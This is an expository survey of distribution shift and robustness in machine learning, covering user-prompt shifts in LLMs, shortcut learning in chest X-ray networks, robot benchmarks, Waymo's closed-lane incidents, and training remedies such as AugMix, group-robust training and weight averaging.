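For a language model, a new group of users can be a distribution shift. *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance* (Seegmiller and Preum, 2026) studies such shifts using WildChat, a collection of a million prompts that people sent to OpenAI's models in 2023 and 2024. Its framework, LENS, pairs training prompts from one source with test prompts from another. Of the 192 pairs, 64 compare earlier months with later ones, 56 compare groups of users (such as early, occasional users and late, frequent ones), and 72 compare places, such as Tokyo and California.

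Seegmiller and Preum fine-tuned three open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters on 27 training sets, producing 81 models. Each model answered 100 prompts from a source not in its training set, and GPT-4o judged whether its answers were better than those of a model fine-tuned on that source. The models trained on other sources lost 73% of these comparisons on average, and 88% when the shift was between user groups.

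The 73% is the share of contests lost, not the size of a drop in performance. A model that gave slightly worse answers every time would lose every contest. In one example, a model trained on the first few months of prompts lost 53% of its contests on prompts from month seven and tied 15%. This is a modest disadvantage, since two equally good models with the same tie rate would each lose 42.5%. The results apply best to small models tuned for a particular set of users, such as a customer-service assistant. They provide little evidence about the largest general models, which learn from far more varied prompts.

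With language benchmarks it is often hard to tell whether a test is a shift at all. Kim, Chung and colleagues (2026), in *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data*, measured how closely a model's training text matches a benchmark in word frequency:

mismatch = −Σ Q(w) × log₂ P(w)

Here Q(w) is the fraction of words in the benchmark that are w, and P(w) is the same fraction for the training text. Suppose a benchmark consists of "cell" and "plant" in equal numbers. The mismatch is 10 bits if each accounts for one in 1,024 words of the training text, and 11 bits if each accounts for one in 2,048.

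Kim and colleagues trained models from scratch on four collections of text and tested them on ten benchmarks. On every benchmark, models were more accurate when the words in their training text matched the benchmark's more closely. FineWeb-Edu, which has a reputation for quality, gave the highest accuracy on science questions, but the older C4 did better on four tests of everyday reasoning, where C4's words were the closer match.

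The collections differ in other ways too, so Kim and colleagues also varied the match within a single collection. They discarded the documents that most increased the mismatch with seven chosen benchmarks, then trained models on equal amounts of what remained. In one collection, accuracy on those seven rose with every step of this filtering, by about 14 points per bit, while accuracy on four other benchmarks showed no trend. A good benchmark score can therefore partly reflect familiar vocabulary, much as CLIP's score on drawings partly reflected familiar drawings. The method counts words and does not look for copied questions, so it does not measure cheating. The models had at most 3.4 billion weights, and the effect may be weaker in larger ones.

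### Robots that repeat what they practised

Robot-control networks turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. Many now score above 90% on LIBERO, a popular set of simulated tabletop tasks whose tests closely resemble its training examples. *LIBERO-Pro2.0* (2026) reports tests with changed scenes and instructions. Robots told to put a can of soup in a basket made the same grasping movement after the can had been removed, and they reached for its usual place when it had been moved. They moved almost identically when the instruction was replaced with meaningless text.

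The full benchmark has 22 changes made before a task starts and 20 made while the robot is working, such as moving the target, blocking the camera or disrupting a movement. People reviewed every changed task six times to make sure it was still possible. The researchers tested 17 control networks on eight tasks, and the table shows the success rates of five of them.

| Network | Unchanged tasks | Changed before the start | Changed during the task |
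|---|---|---|---|
| LingBot-VA | 98.5% | 68.7% | 81.8% |
| FastWAM | 97.8% | 55.9% | 70.1% |
| MolmoAct2 | 97.2% | 71.2% | 76.9% |
| π0.5 | 93.3% | 66.7% | 73.8% |
| OpenVLA | 64.6% | 33.9% | 36.4% |

Across all 17 networks, success fell by an average of 32 points for changes made before the task and 26.5 points for changes made during it. The weakest networks on the unchanged tasks also did worst on the changed ones, so scores on the unchanged tasks partly predict robustness, but they are a poor guide among the top networks. For example, FastWAM beat π0.5 by 4.5 points on the unchanged tasks but trailed it by 10.8 points when the scene had changed before the task. Two networks designed for robustness lost 33 and 35 points in that setting, slightly more than average.

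Success rates also differed widely between kinds of change, which the averages don't show. With one fault in how movements are carried out, 15 of the 17 networks succeeded at most 5% of the time, while X-VLA succeeded 72% of the time and LingBot-VA 87%. However, LingBot-VA succeeded only 6% of the time when the camera had moved before the task began, compared with 61% when it moved partway through.

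Rewording the instruction reduced success the least, and most networks still succeeded about 90% of the time. This may be weak evidence of robustness, because a robot that ignores its instructions would pass the same test.

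## Case reports from hospitals and roads

Networks in hospitals and on roads face changes that nobody planned, unlike the robots that reached for missing cans, which failed in a simulator after changes researchers had planned. A documented failure in a hospital or on a road shows that a fault occurs outside the laboratory, but not how common it is. It usually does not show that the network alone was responsible, because staff, equipment and other software also affect the outcome.

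### Pneumonia networks and the hospitals they learned from

In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (2018), Zech, Badgeley and colleagues trained convolutional networks to find signs of pneumonia in chest X-rays, then tested them at hospitals that had supplied no training images. The screening task was simulated, but it used 158,323 real X-rays from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center, Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, and a patient-care network in Indiana.

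The score in the table, AUC, is the chance that a network ranks a random X-ray with pneumonia above a random one without it. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

| Trained at | Tested at NIH | Tested at Mount Sinai | Tested on both, pooled | Tested in Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
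| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

The networks trained at NIH and at Mount Sinai each did worse at the other hospital. The network that scored 0.931 on the two hospitals' pooled X-rays scored only 0.733 and 0.805 when each hospital's X-rays were tested separately. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of Mount Sinai's X-rays and 1.2% of NIH's, so a network could do well on the pooled test partly by recognising which hospital an X-ray came from.

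A rule can score well on the pooled X-rays without examining the lungs, by ranking every Mount Sinai X-ray as more likely to show pneumonia than every NIH one. About 91% of the pooled X-rays with pneumonia came from Mount Sinai, and about 80% of those without it came from NIH. Given a random pair of X-rays, one with pneumonia and one without, the rule ranks them correctly about 73% of the time and ties about 25% of the time, when both come from the same hospital. Counting each tie as half gives a score of 0.86. Zech and colleagues tried such a rule and measured 0.861, higher than any of their networks scored at a single hospital.

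The fall from 0.931 to 0.815 in Indiana therefore reflects an inflated pooled score rather than a breakdown on unfamiliar X-rays, since the network scored about 0.815 on Mount Sinai's X-rays alone. A hospital that relied on the pooled score would still have been badly misled. With the threshold set to catch at least 95% of pneumonia cases, the network correctly cleared 71% of the pneumonia-free X-rays in the pooled test but only 23% in Indiana.

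Zech and colleagues trained a separate network to identify the hospital where an X-ray was taken. It was right for 22,050 of 22,062 NIH test pictures and 8,386 of 8,388 from Mount Sinai. One strong cue was a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the picture to mark left or right. The token was not essential, though. When the researchers divided NIH pictures into 49 regions, an average of 36 were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty.

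Another network could tell images from Mount Sinai's inpatient wards and emergency department apart without error. The two departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and the emergency department's images were stored with black and white reversed. The researchers noticed the reversal only when they looked through the images. Pneumonia was also more common on the wards than in the emergency department (41.1% versus 32.8%), so even a network built for one hospital could use the scanner as a shortcut for predicting pneumonia.

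A network that can identify the hospital may not use that information to diagnose pneumonia. Zech and colleagues tested this by building five training sets, each with 10,000 patients from NIH and 10,000 from Mount Sinai. In every set, 5% of patients had pneumonia, and only the split of those cases between the hospitals changed.

| Pneumonia rate at NIH | Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai | AUC on both hospitals | AUC in Indiana |
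|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.849 | 0.683 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.899 | 0.641 |

When the hospital was a stronger predictor of the diagnosis, the network did better on new patients from the same two hospitals but no better on patients from Indiana. This is stronger evidence than most case reports offer, because the researchers changed one factor and measured the effect. The improvement at the two hospitals is more certain than the decline in Indiana, where only 39 X-rays showed pneumonia and the margins of error are wide.

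The drops in performance between real hospitals are harder to explain. Mount Sinai's labels came from a program that counted an X-ray as positive if the radiologist mentioned pneumonia as a possibility, a looser standard than the other two used. Some of the networks' apparent errors may reflect this difference in labeling. Most of Mount Sinai's X-rays were also portable scans of inpatients, while Indiana's were all of outpatients.

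### COVID-19 detectors

Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, researchers reported networks that detected the disease accurately from chest X-rays. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, traced which parts of the images affected such networks' answers. They found that the networks relied on confounding factors rather than signs of disease and failed at new hospitals. *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* (2025) lists the patient's position and text printed on the image as typical confounding cues.

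DeGrave and colleagues blamed the way developers had gathered the data, calling it a "nearly ideal scenario" for learning shortcuts. The pneumonia experiment shows why the source of the X-rays matters. If most of the positive X-rays come from one place and most of the negative ones from another, any difference in equipment or image processing helps predict the label.

Later work looked for shortcuts in the datasets. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* (2023) describes networks, called shortcut detectives, that test whether a property such as sharpness or contrast separates the positive pictures from the negative ones. If a detective's AUC differs significantly from 0.5, the dataset contains that shortcut. The detectives detected sharpness and contrast shortcuts in COVIDx, an early open collection assembled by computer scientists, but neither shortcut in three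 collections curated by medical professionals. Those three collections may still contain other shortcuts, such as telltale text labels, which a sharpness detective would not detect.

DeGrave and colleagues warn that testing a network at a new hospital is not a sufficient safeguard. An example from Zech and colleagues shows why. Doctors treat a pneumothorax, or collapsed lung, with a chest tube, and these tubes often appear in NIH's X-rays of the condition. A network might learn to detect the tube. Since other hospitals also use tubes, it could pass a test on their X-rays and still miss untreated patients in an emergency department, who most need the diagnosis.

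*A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* reports that the shortcut problem is not confined to COVID-19 or to particular network designs, and that more data does not necessarily remove it. It cites shortcuts as a major reason why a review one year into the pandemic found so few clinically viable models. These conclusions come from earlier research, not from tests of the newest medical image models. They are good reason to check a new model for shortcuts, but they don't show how often shortcuts will occur.

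### Eye screening in Thai clinics

Diabetes can damage the retina, a condition called diabetic retinopathy, and a photograph of the back of the eye can reveal the damage before the patient loses sight. Google developed a network to read these photographs and worked with Thailand's Ministry of Public Health to study its use in clinics in the provinces of Pathum Thani and Chiang Mai (Google, *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center*).

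*A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics* (Beede, Baylor and colleagues, 2020) draws on observations of and interviews with nurses at eleven clinics. The researchers found that social and physical conditions in the clinics affected both the network's performance and the nurses' work. Previously, nurses had assessed the eye photographs themselves before sending them to an ophthalmologist, and some nurses were better at this than others. The network is therefore fairly compared with this uneven service, not with a specialist reading every photograph the same day.

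Photographs too poor to grade are a particular problem in this kind of screening, and accuracy figures can hide them. One earlier validation on patients from Thailand's national screening programme used 25,326 images, all gradable. Such a test measures how well a network reads usable photographs, but not how many patients leave the clinic with a result. Suppose a system rejects the photographs of 200 patients in every 1,000 and is right about 95% of the rest. It gives a correct answer to 760 patients, or 76%. The 200 patients whose photographs were rejected may need another photograph or a trip to a specialist.

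*Real time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning* reports a prospective trial in the national programme that did count these patients. The trial screened 7,651 people between December 2018 and March 2020. The system read each photograph on the spot, and retina specialists checked every image as a precaution. The system was 94.7% accurate for sight-threatening disease. The clinics referred 2,412 patients (31.5%) for eye disease, poor eyesight or ungradable images, so this figure is not a rejection rate.

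Unlike the X-ray studies, the Thai evidence doesn't show a network relying on a false cue. A cautious system may be right to reject a bad photograph, though this burdens the clinic and the patient. Better cameras or more time for each photograph might help as much as a better network.

### Waymo's cars in closed freeway lanes

On November 5, 2026, three Waymo driverless taxis drove into an active construction closure on U.S. Route 101 near Burlingame, California. The next day, another tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic in San Francisco. California's Department of Motor Vehicles called Waymo's driverless freeway operations an "imminent hazard to public safety" (Associated Press, *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*, 2026) and banned them effective November 11. Waymo then stopped using freeways throughout the United States, though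 it had allowed them in only five of its 13 service areas (Aguilar Prieto, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*, 2026).

In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), a filing with the US road-safety regulator, Waymo described 13 earlier, similar events from the spring. In April, six cars in Phoenix drove past ramp-closure signs into planned construction zones. On May 18, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area passed between the cones that marked a closed lane. Waymo recalled 3,871 vehicles, began returning to freeways on June 25, and finished updating the vehicles' software on June 29.

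Eight more closed-lane incidents followed the repair, between October 1 and November 6. Wilkins (2026), in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles*, reports that Waymo updated the software again on November 6 to reduce the cars' exposure to closed lanes, but that three more cars entered lanes marked off with cones on November 9. A new recall covered 4,488 vehicles. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, reports that at the end of November its only fix was still to keep the cars off freeways.

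Nobody has publicly traced these events to a single part of the system. A driverless car has to perceive the cones, plan a safe path around them and, where possible, know about the closure in advance from its map or another source. In the July filing with NHTSA, Waymo attributed the spring events to giving too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards "and/or failing to recognize the construction zone". The first is a planning fault and the second a perception fault. The wording leaves open whether one or both occurred, and the form's field for the cause is blank.

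Waymo's repair addressed all three possibilities by improving the recognition of construction zones, giving them higher priority relative to other hazards, and changing its operations to identify planned zones better. For the autumn incidents, Wilkins quotes the fault as "improperly recognizing and failing to avoid" closed lanes, which again covers both perception and planning. The July filing describes the driving system as a whole without singling out a neural network, so these incidents are not proven cases of a non-robust representation.

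They are better evidence of how hard it is to fix a fault for every situation in which it might occur. Waymo's record with school buses also suggests this difficulty. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that federal investigators are examining whether a software update in late 2025 failed to stop the cars from passing buses with flashing red lights. Most of the violations happened after Waymo had said the remedy was in place. But a growing fleet also encounters more buses and roadworks, so comparing incident counts before and after an update cannot alone show how much the update helped.

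Waymo's overall crash record is much better than these incidents might suggest. Rivers notes that the company says its cars are involved in 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers. The comparison is Waymo's own and dates from September, before the autumn incidents.

Those incidents would not have changed the figure anyway, because Waymo says that none of the closed-lane events caused a collision or an injury. A car can crash less often than people do and still endanger road workers by handling one rare situation badly. The count of eleven incidents in 40 days does not show whether the cars handle closed lanes worse than people do. That comparison would require a rate, based on how many closed lanes the cars avoided, and the same figures for human drivers.

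## Trials of training methods meant to reduce fragility

Researchers can test a remedy for fragility by training the same network with and without it and comparing the two versions on the same images. In such trials, most remedies help mainly with image changes that resemble the ones used in training. Averaging a pretrained network's weights with those of its fine-tuned version has helped with a wider range of changes, but only for networks that were robust to begin with.

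### Random alterations

Image augmentation alters training pictures at random and keeps their labels. Its main weakness is that a network can adapt to the particular alterations, so training on one kind of blur or noise may help little with another. With *AugMix*, Hendrycks, Mu and colleagues (2019) tried to make the alterations too varied to memorise.

AugMix makes three copies of a picture and puts each through a random chain of one to three simple operations, such as rotating it or shifting it sideways. It blends the three copies in random proportions, then blends the result with the original so that the object stays recognisable. The researchers left out operations that overlapped with the damage in the ImageNet-C test, such as changes in contrast, so that these would appear only in the test.

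AugMix also adds a term to the loss. The network gives category probabilities p₁, p₂ and p₃ for the original and two altered versions, and the new term measures how much they disagree:

disagreement = ⅓ × [KL(p₁, M) + KL(p₂, M) + KL(p₃, M)]

M is the average of the three predictions, and KL(p, M) is the sum of p × ln(p ÷ M) over the categories. Suppose the choice is between cat and dog, and the network gives "cat" 90% for the original and the first altered version but 30% for the second. The average for "cat" is then 70%, and the disagreement is 0.19. The disagreement would be zero if all three predictions matched.

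For ResNet-50 on ImageNet, AugMix cut the average corruption error from 80.6% to 68.4% and the error on undamaged pictures from 23.9% to 22.4%. It requires more computation because each training step processes three versions of every picture. In tests of a smaller network on CIFAR-10, most of the improvement came from the variety added by random chains, which alone cut the error on damaged pictures from 26.9% to 17.0%. Adding blending reduced it to 13.1%, and adding the disagreement term reduced it further to 11.2%.

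Leaving the test's own operations out of training does not make the test fully independent of training. Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021), in *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*, found that training on overlaid, shifted copies of a picture helped with motion blur, because the overlaid copies look blurred. Colour changes did not help with motion blur. The team then compared 512 combinations of operations, using a network's activations to measure how close the nearest altered picture came to each kind of damage. For 12 of the 15 kinds, closeness predicted well which combinations would give low error.

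They then created 30 new types of image corruption, kept the ten least similar to those in ImageNet-C, and set their severity so that a standard ResNet-50 had about the same error rate on both sets. The table gives raw error rates, without the usual scaling by AlexNet's error.

| Training | Error on ImageNet-C | Error on the new damage | Gain on ImageNet-C | Gain on the new damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
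| Ordinary | 58.1% | 57.7% | – | – |
| Stylised and ordinary pictures | 52.4% | 55.8% | 5.7 | 1.9 |
| Noise added to patches | 49.3% | 56.6% | 8.8 | 1.1 |
| AugMix | 49.2% | 52.4% | 8.9 | 5.3 |
| DeepAugment and AugMix | 41.0% | 48.3% | 17.1 | 9.4 |

AugMix and training with patches of noise had performed equally well on ImageNet-C, but on a new set of corruptions AugMix kept about 60% of its gain and patches of noise kept about an eighth. Even AugMix barely helped with inverse sparkles, one of the new corruptions, reducing error only from 76.7% to 76.4%. Networks whose robustness came mainly from other sources, such as more data or a newer design, did not do consistently worse on the new set, which suggests that it is not simply harder.

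### Whether stylised pictures work by teaching shape

Training on stylised pictures raises both shape bias and robustness to image corruption, so it can't show whether one causes the other. Mummadi and colleagues separated the two by training ResNet-18s on photographs from 20 ImageNet categories and varying the extra pictures each network saw. Edge maps (white outlines on black) supplied shape without texture or style. Other sets added painted styles to the edge maps, or blended the painted edge maps equally with photographs. All the networks scored about 87% on ordinary photographs.

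| Extra training pictures | Shape answers on 100 conflict images | Texture answers | Accuracy on damaged pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11 | 39 | 64.7% |
| Stylised photographs | 34 | 2 | 77.6% |
| Edge maps | 46 | 15 | 62.0% |
| Stylised edge maps | 55 | 6 | 71.8% |
| Edge maps, then stylised photographs | 62 | 5 | 71.6% |
| Stylised edge maps blended with photographs | 22 | 13 | 79.0% |

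Training with edge maps quadrupled the number of shape answers and slightly lowered accuracy on damaged pictures. The most robust network gave only 22 shape answers. The same pattern appeared in ResNet-50 and two other designs. Styles taken from other ImageNet photographs worked nearly as well as paintings, so varied appearance in pictures that still look fairly natural seems to be what matters.

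In another experiment, the team froze nearly all of an ordinary network's weights and retrained only the numbers that rescale and shift each detector's activations, using pictures with one kind of damage. Accuracy on blurred pictures rose from 43.0% to 77.3%. This suggests that ordinary networks already detect robust cues but give them too little weight. The method is not a remedy, because it trains on the same kind of damage it is tested on.

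Tripathi, Singh and colleagues (2022) still attribute robustness to shape in *Robustifying Deep Vision Models Through Shape Sensitization*. Their method lays the edges of one picture over a scrambled copy of another and uses the first picture's label, so the network has to tell an object's outline from stray lines. It lowered ResNet-50's corruption error from 75.0% to 58.5% and raised its accuracy on uncorrupted images from 76.4% to 77.1%.

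However, these training pictures resemble the blend in the last row of the table, which gave high robustness with little shape bias. Tripathi and colleagues compared their method with an earlier one that uses stylised pictures. Both networks named the shape in 21.4% of conflict images, yet the new network's corruption error was nine points lower. The new network also recognised more edge drawings, 35.6% against 22.5%, so the evidence that relying on shape improves robustness depends on how one measures that reliance.

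### Training for the worst group

Varied alterations are useful when nobody knows which change is coming, but developers who already know the shortcut can train against it directly. The standard test is Waterbirds, which Sagawa, Koh and colleagues (2019) made for *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* by placing photographed birds on new backgrounds. The network has to tell waterbirds from landbirds, and each type appears on both land and water, making four groups. Waterbirds usually appear on water, and only 56 of the 4,795 training pictures show one on land.

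Ordinary training lowers the average loss over all pictures. The group-robust objective lowers the loss of whichever group is doing worst:

min over θ of max over g of E[L(f(x; θ), y) for pictures in group g]

Suppose 99% of pictures belong to a common group and 1% to a rare one. One network has a loss of 0.05 on the common group and 2 on the rare one, for an average of 0.07. A second has losses of 0.15 and 0.3, for an average of 0.15. Ordinary training minimizes average loss and so favors the first network, even though the second is better under the group-robust objective.

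The objective often failed on its own because a large network can classify every training picture correctly, which brings the loss close to zero in all groups and leaves nothing to improve. Sagawa and colleagues therefore kept the network from fitting the training data perfectly by strongly penalizing large weights or stopping training early.

The table also covers two other tasks. In CelebA, the network classifies the hair colour of celebrities, and blond men are rare. In MultiNLI, a language model predicts whether one sentence contradicts another, and the shortcut is to rely on words such as "never".

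| Training | Waterbirds, average accuracy | Waterbirds, worst group | CelebA, worst group | MultiNLI, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, full length | 97.3% | 60.0% | 41.1% | 65.7% |
| Group-robust, full length | 97.4% | 76.9% | 41.1% | 66.4% |
| Ordinary, stopped early | 93.8% | 6.7% | 25.0% | 66.0% |
| Group-robust, stopped early | 93.2% | 86.0% | 88.3% | 77.7% |

Stopping early without the new objective gave very poor results on Waterbirds, so the gain depends on both early stopping and the new objective. Together they lowered average accuracy there by about four points. The method also needs a group label for every training picture to show which pictures to count together, so somebody must suspect the shortcut before training starts. At Mount Sinai, nobody could have labelled the X-rays that had black and white reversed until the researchers noticed the reversal.

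### Retraining only the last layer

*Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2022) starts from the idea that ordinary training already teaches the network to detect the bird as well as the background. The method freezes every layer except the last, which it refits on a small set in which all groups are equally common. For the imaginary cow detector, this would keep the outline and grass cues but refit their weights on pictures where grass is equally common with and without a cow. Grass would then no longer help predict whether a picture contains a cow, so its weight would shrink.

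On Waterbirds, this raised worst-group accuracy from about 75% to 93%, with an average accuracy of 94%. The starting figure is higher than the 60% above because the two teams trained their ordinary networks differently, so the 93% does not prove that the method beats group-robust training. The method needs far fewer group labels than group-robust training. In Waterbirds, these labels can come from the validation set, which has 1,199 pictures according to *Group Distributionally Robust Knowledge Distillation* (2023).

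In *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023) found that last-layer retraining on medical data can improve performance on the worst group but leaves the network susceptible to shortcuts. A new last layer can only reweight the features that earlier layers produce, so it cannot recover a sign of disease that those layers never learned to detect.

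Other methods try to find the neglected groups without group labels. In *Just Train Twice* (2021), Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues trained a network briefly, collected the training pictures it got wrong, and trained a second network with those pictures weighted more heavily. When a network relies on background, its errors are mostly birds on unusual backgrounds, so they can partly replace group labels. Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 86.7%, compared with 72.6% for ordinary training and 91.4% for the group-robust method.

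Liu and colleagues still used group labels on a validation set to choose their method's settings. *Trained Models Tell Us How to Make Them Robust to Spurious Correlation* (2024) describes a method meant to remove that need as well, which retrains the last layer on a balanced mix of high-loss and low-loss pictures. Mislabelled pictures also have high loss, so any method of this kind may end up emphasising mistakes in the data.

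### Methods for unseen domains

Group-robust training assumes that every group appears in the training data, but a hospital buying a diagnostic network may have supplied none of that data. Robey (2024), in *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning*, describes the aim of domain generalisation as learning from several training distributions to do well on unseen ones. Many methods for this train a network to represent images from different sources in the same way, in the hope that whatever the sources share will also hold in a new one.

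In *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020) tested training methods meant to reduce fragility under equal conditions. Their benchmark, DomainBed, covers seven datasets, including the camera-trap pictures from Beery and colleagues. They trained networks on all domains but one and measured accuracy on the one left out. With careful tuning, no method beat ordinary training by more than one percentage point. Much of the progress reported earlier apparently came from comparing new methods with poorly tuned ordinary networks.

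A developer who picks settings by looking at results on the new domain is no longer testing on an unseen domain. Robey's trials used three different rules for choosing settings. For DomainBed he used pictures from the training domains, for a set of coloured digits he held out one domain at a time, and for tissue and satellite images he used a separate validation set from outside the training distribution. Scores obtained under different rules are hard to compare.

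Newer methods have made real but small gains, and ordinary training is still the baseline that a new method has to beat. Robey reports better results than earlier methods on medical images, molecules and photographs. In *SWAD* (2021), Cha and colleagues averaged the weights from many moments of a single training run and beat the previous best method by an average of 1.6 points across five of DomainBed's collections.

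### Fine-tuning and averaged weights

Most developers now fine-tune a large pretrained model on a narrower dataset, which can undo some of its robustness. In *Robust Fine-tuning of Zero-shot Models* (2021), Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues measured the loss with a large CLIP model and found a simple way to reverse it:

new weights = (1 − α) × pretrained weights + α × fine-tuned weights

| Weights | ImageNet accuracy | Average on five shifted test sets |
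|---|---|---|
| Pretrained CLIP | 76.6% | 73.4% |
| Fine-tuned on ImageNet | 86.2% | 68.6% |
| Halfway between (α = 0.5) | 86.8% | 76.9% |

Fine-tuning raised accuracy on ImageNet by almost ten points but lowered it on the shifted sets by almost five. A model with weights halfway between those of the original and fine-tuned models was more accurate than either on both measures. Calculating these weights takes one pass over the stored weights, and the resulting model runs as fast as before.

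Averaging the weights of two single-layer networks gives the same result as averaging their scores. For deep networks this is only approximately true, and it depends on fine-tuning moving the weights only a short way from where they started. Averaging the weights of two networks trained separately from scratch would usually produce a useless network, because a unit that detects wheels in one might detect fur in the other.

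### A visual diet modelled on childhood

Newborns see a blurred, faint and nearly colourless world. In *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust and shape-based AI vision*, Lu, Thorat and colleagues (2025) tested whether networks benefit from starting their training with similar images. They combined measurements of human sight from birth to age 25 and filtered the training pictures to match, advancing the simulated age by one, two or four months with each pass through the data.

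Sharpness, contrast and colour improve together on this schedule, but at different rates. The program blurs each picture by an amount inversely proportional to visual acuity. In a picture 224 pixels wide, the blur has a spread of about 9 pixels for a newborn's 20/600 vision and 0.3 pixels for an adult's 20/20 vision. For contrast, the program splits the picture into coarse and fine wave patterns and deletes those too weak for the simulated child to see. For colour, it mixes the picture with a grey copy and raises the share of colour from zero to 100%.

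The team trained ResNet-50s with and without the diet on ecoset (1.5 million pictures in 565 everyday categories), a smaller version of ecoset with 280,000 pictures, and ImageNet. All the networks were trained with the same ordinary augmentations. On ecoset, the ordinary network had a shape bias of 34% and an accuracy of 63.0%. The mildest diet raised shape bias to 70% and accuracy to 65.0%. A stronger diet raised shape bias to 83% but lowered accuracy by 4.3 points, and the strongest raised shape bias to 90%, which is within the human range.

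When the team shuffled the ages, so that the network was trained on the same distortions in random order, shape bias was lower for most of training. The order therefore increases shape bias beyond the effect of augmentation alone. Contrast had the largest effect of the three aspects. It gave a shape bias of 73% by itself, compared with 41% for sharpness and 85% for all three together. Earlier work on infant-like training had concentrated on blur.

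A shape-bias score can rise for the wrong reasons, so a second test is useful. It uses scenes whose parts form a hidden outline, such as a city laid out in the shape of a cat. The network trained on the strongest diet identified the hidden shape in 36.2% of pictures, compared with 8.7% for an ordinary ResNet-50 and 14.3% for one trained on stylised pictures. GPT-4o, since replaced, identified 15.2%, but its instructions asked for an ImageNet category without mentioning hidden shapes, so naming the scene was a reasonable answer.

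The diet roughly doubled accuracy on pictures heavily damaged by noise, blur or bad weather. The gain on blur is unsurprising because the diet includes blur, but it includes no added noise or snow. The results against deliberate attacks are much weaker evidence of robustness. Accuracy under projected gradient descent rose from 11% to 39%, but the attack could change each pixel value by at most 0.001, about a thirtieth of the usual limit of 8/255. Adversarial training did better against such attacks but worse against random noise, and it took 4.6 times as much computation as the diet.

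### Which gains carry over

The tests of the diet covered damage, attacks and hidden shapes, but not photographs from unfamiliar places, on which several other remedies have failed. In the street-photograph trial by Hendrycks and colleagues, for example, AugMix lowered the error on French shops only from 56.7% to 55.4%. Using photographs from an older camera, by contrast, raised an ordinary network's error only from 27.2% to 28.6%, so a remedy had little added error to remove.

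The same team tested networks on clothing photographed at new sizes, angles and distances, or partly hidden. The recognition score, where higher is better, fell from 77.6 on familiar pictures to 55.1 on the changed ones. Pretraining on ten times as much labelled data raised both scores by 3.2 points, leaving the gap unchanged. Blanking out random rectangles during training, a method designed for hidden objects, raised the score on heavily hidden clothes from 41.2 to 42.6. Training on stylised pictures raised it to 43.2, although that method was not designed for this problem.

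Pretraining, too, may help mainly when the pretraining pictures resemble those in the test. A large network's error on paintings, toys and other renditions fell from 57.5% to 24.2% after pretraining on a billion Instagram pictures, while pretraining on ImageNet's full collection of photographs barely helped a smaller network. Instagram has a lot of artwork, so the large network may have already seen every style in the test, though Taori and colleagues note that nobody knows how many renditions its pretraining pictures contain.

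Averaging weights also helped when viewpoint and setting changed. On ObjectNet's household objects, fine-tuning lowered CLIP's accuracy from 69.1% to 63.3%, and averaging raised it to 71.1%. Most of that gain was accuracy that CLIP had lost in fine-tuning, so the method depends on starting with a model already made robust by training on enough varied data.

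## Measurements of how much data networks need

Much of the robustness of the best image models comes from enormous training sets, such as CLIP's 400 million pictures. Researchers have measured the need for data most thoroughly in language models, whose loss falls more and more slowly as the training text grows. Current models are trained on about a hundred thousand times as many words as a child hears by age 13. Learning grammar takes less text than that ratio suggests. Small models trained on as many words as a child hears get most common constructions right, but they still do badly on rarer constructions and at keeping track of what a text describes.

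### The scaling law

In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), Hoffmann and colleagues trained more than 400 language models, with 70 million to over 16 billion weights, on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens. They summarised the results in a scaling law:

L = E + A/Nᵃ + B/Dᵇ

L is the loss after training, N the number of weights and D the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain even with unlimited weights and text, because text is never fully predictable. A/Nᵃ is the extra loss from having too few weights, and B/Dᵇ, the data term, is the extra loss from having too little text. A and B set the size of the last two terms, and the exponents a and b set how quickly they shrink as N and D grow.

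Multiplying the data by k divides the data term by kᵇ, so halving the term takes 2^(1/b) times as much data. This factor depends heavily on b, and Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) found in *Chinchilla Scaling* that the published value of b was wrong.

| Constants | E | A | a | B | b | Data needed to halve the data term |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published, 2022 | 1.6934 | 406.4 | 0.3392 | 410.7 | 0.2849 | 11.4 times as much |
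| Refitted, 2024 | 1.8172 | 482.01 | 0.3478 | 2085.43 | 0.3658 | 6.7 times as much |

Besiroglu and colleagues recovered 240 of the original results from the colours of the dots in a published chart, then fitted the formula again. Hoffmann's team confirmed that their original fit was wrong because their program averaged the errors over the training runs instead of adding them up, which made it stop before it reached the best fit. The new fit gives an optimum of about 20 training tokens per weight, in line with two of the team's other methods, while the published constants imply about 70. The new b has a standard error of 0.02, and two standard errors either way put the factor between 5.5 and 8.4, which excludes 11.4.

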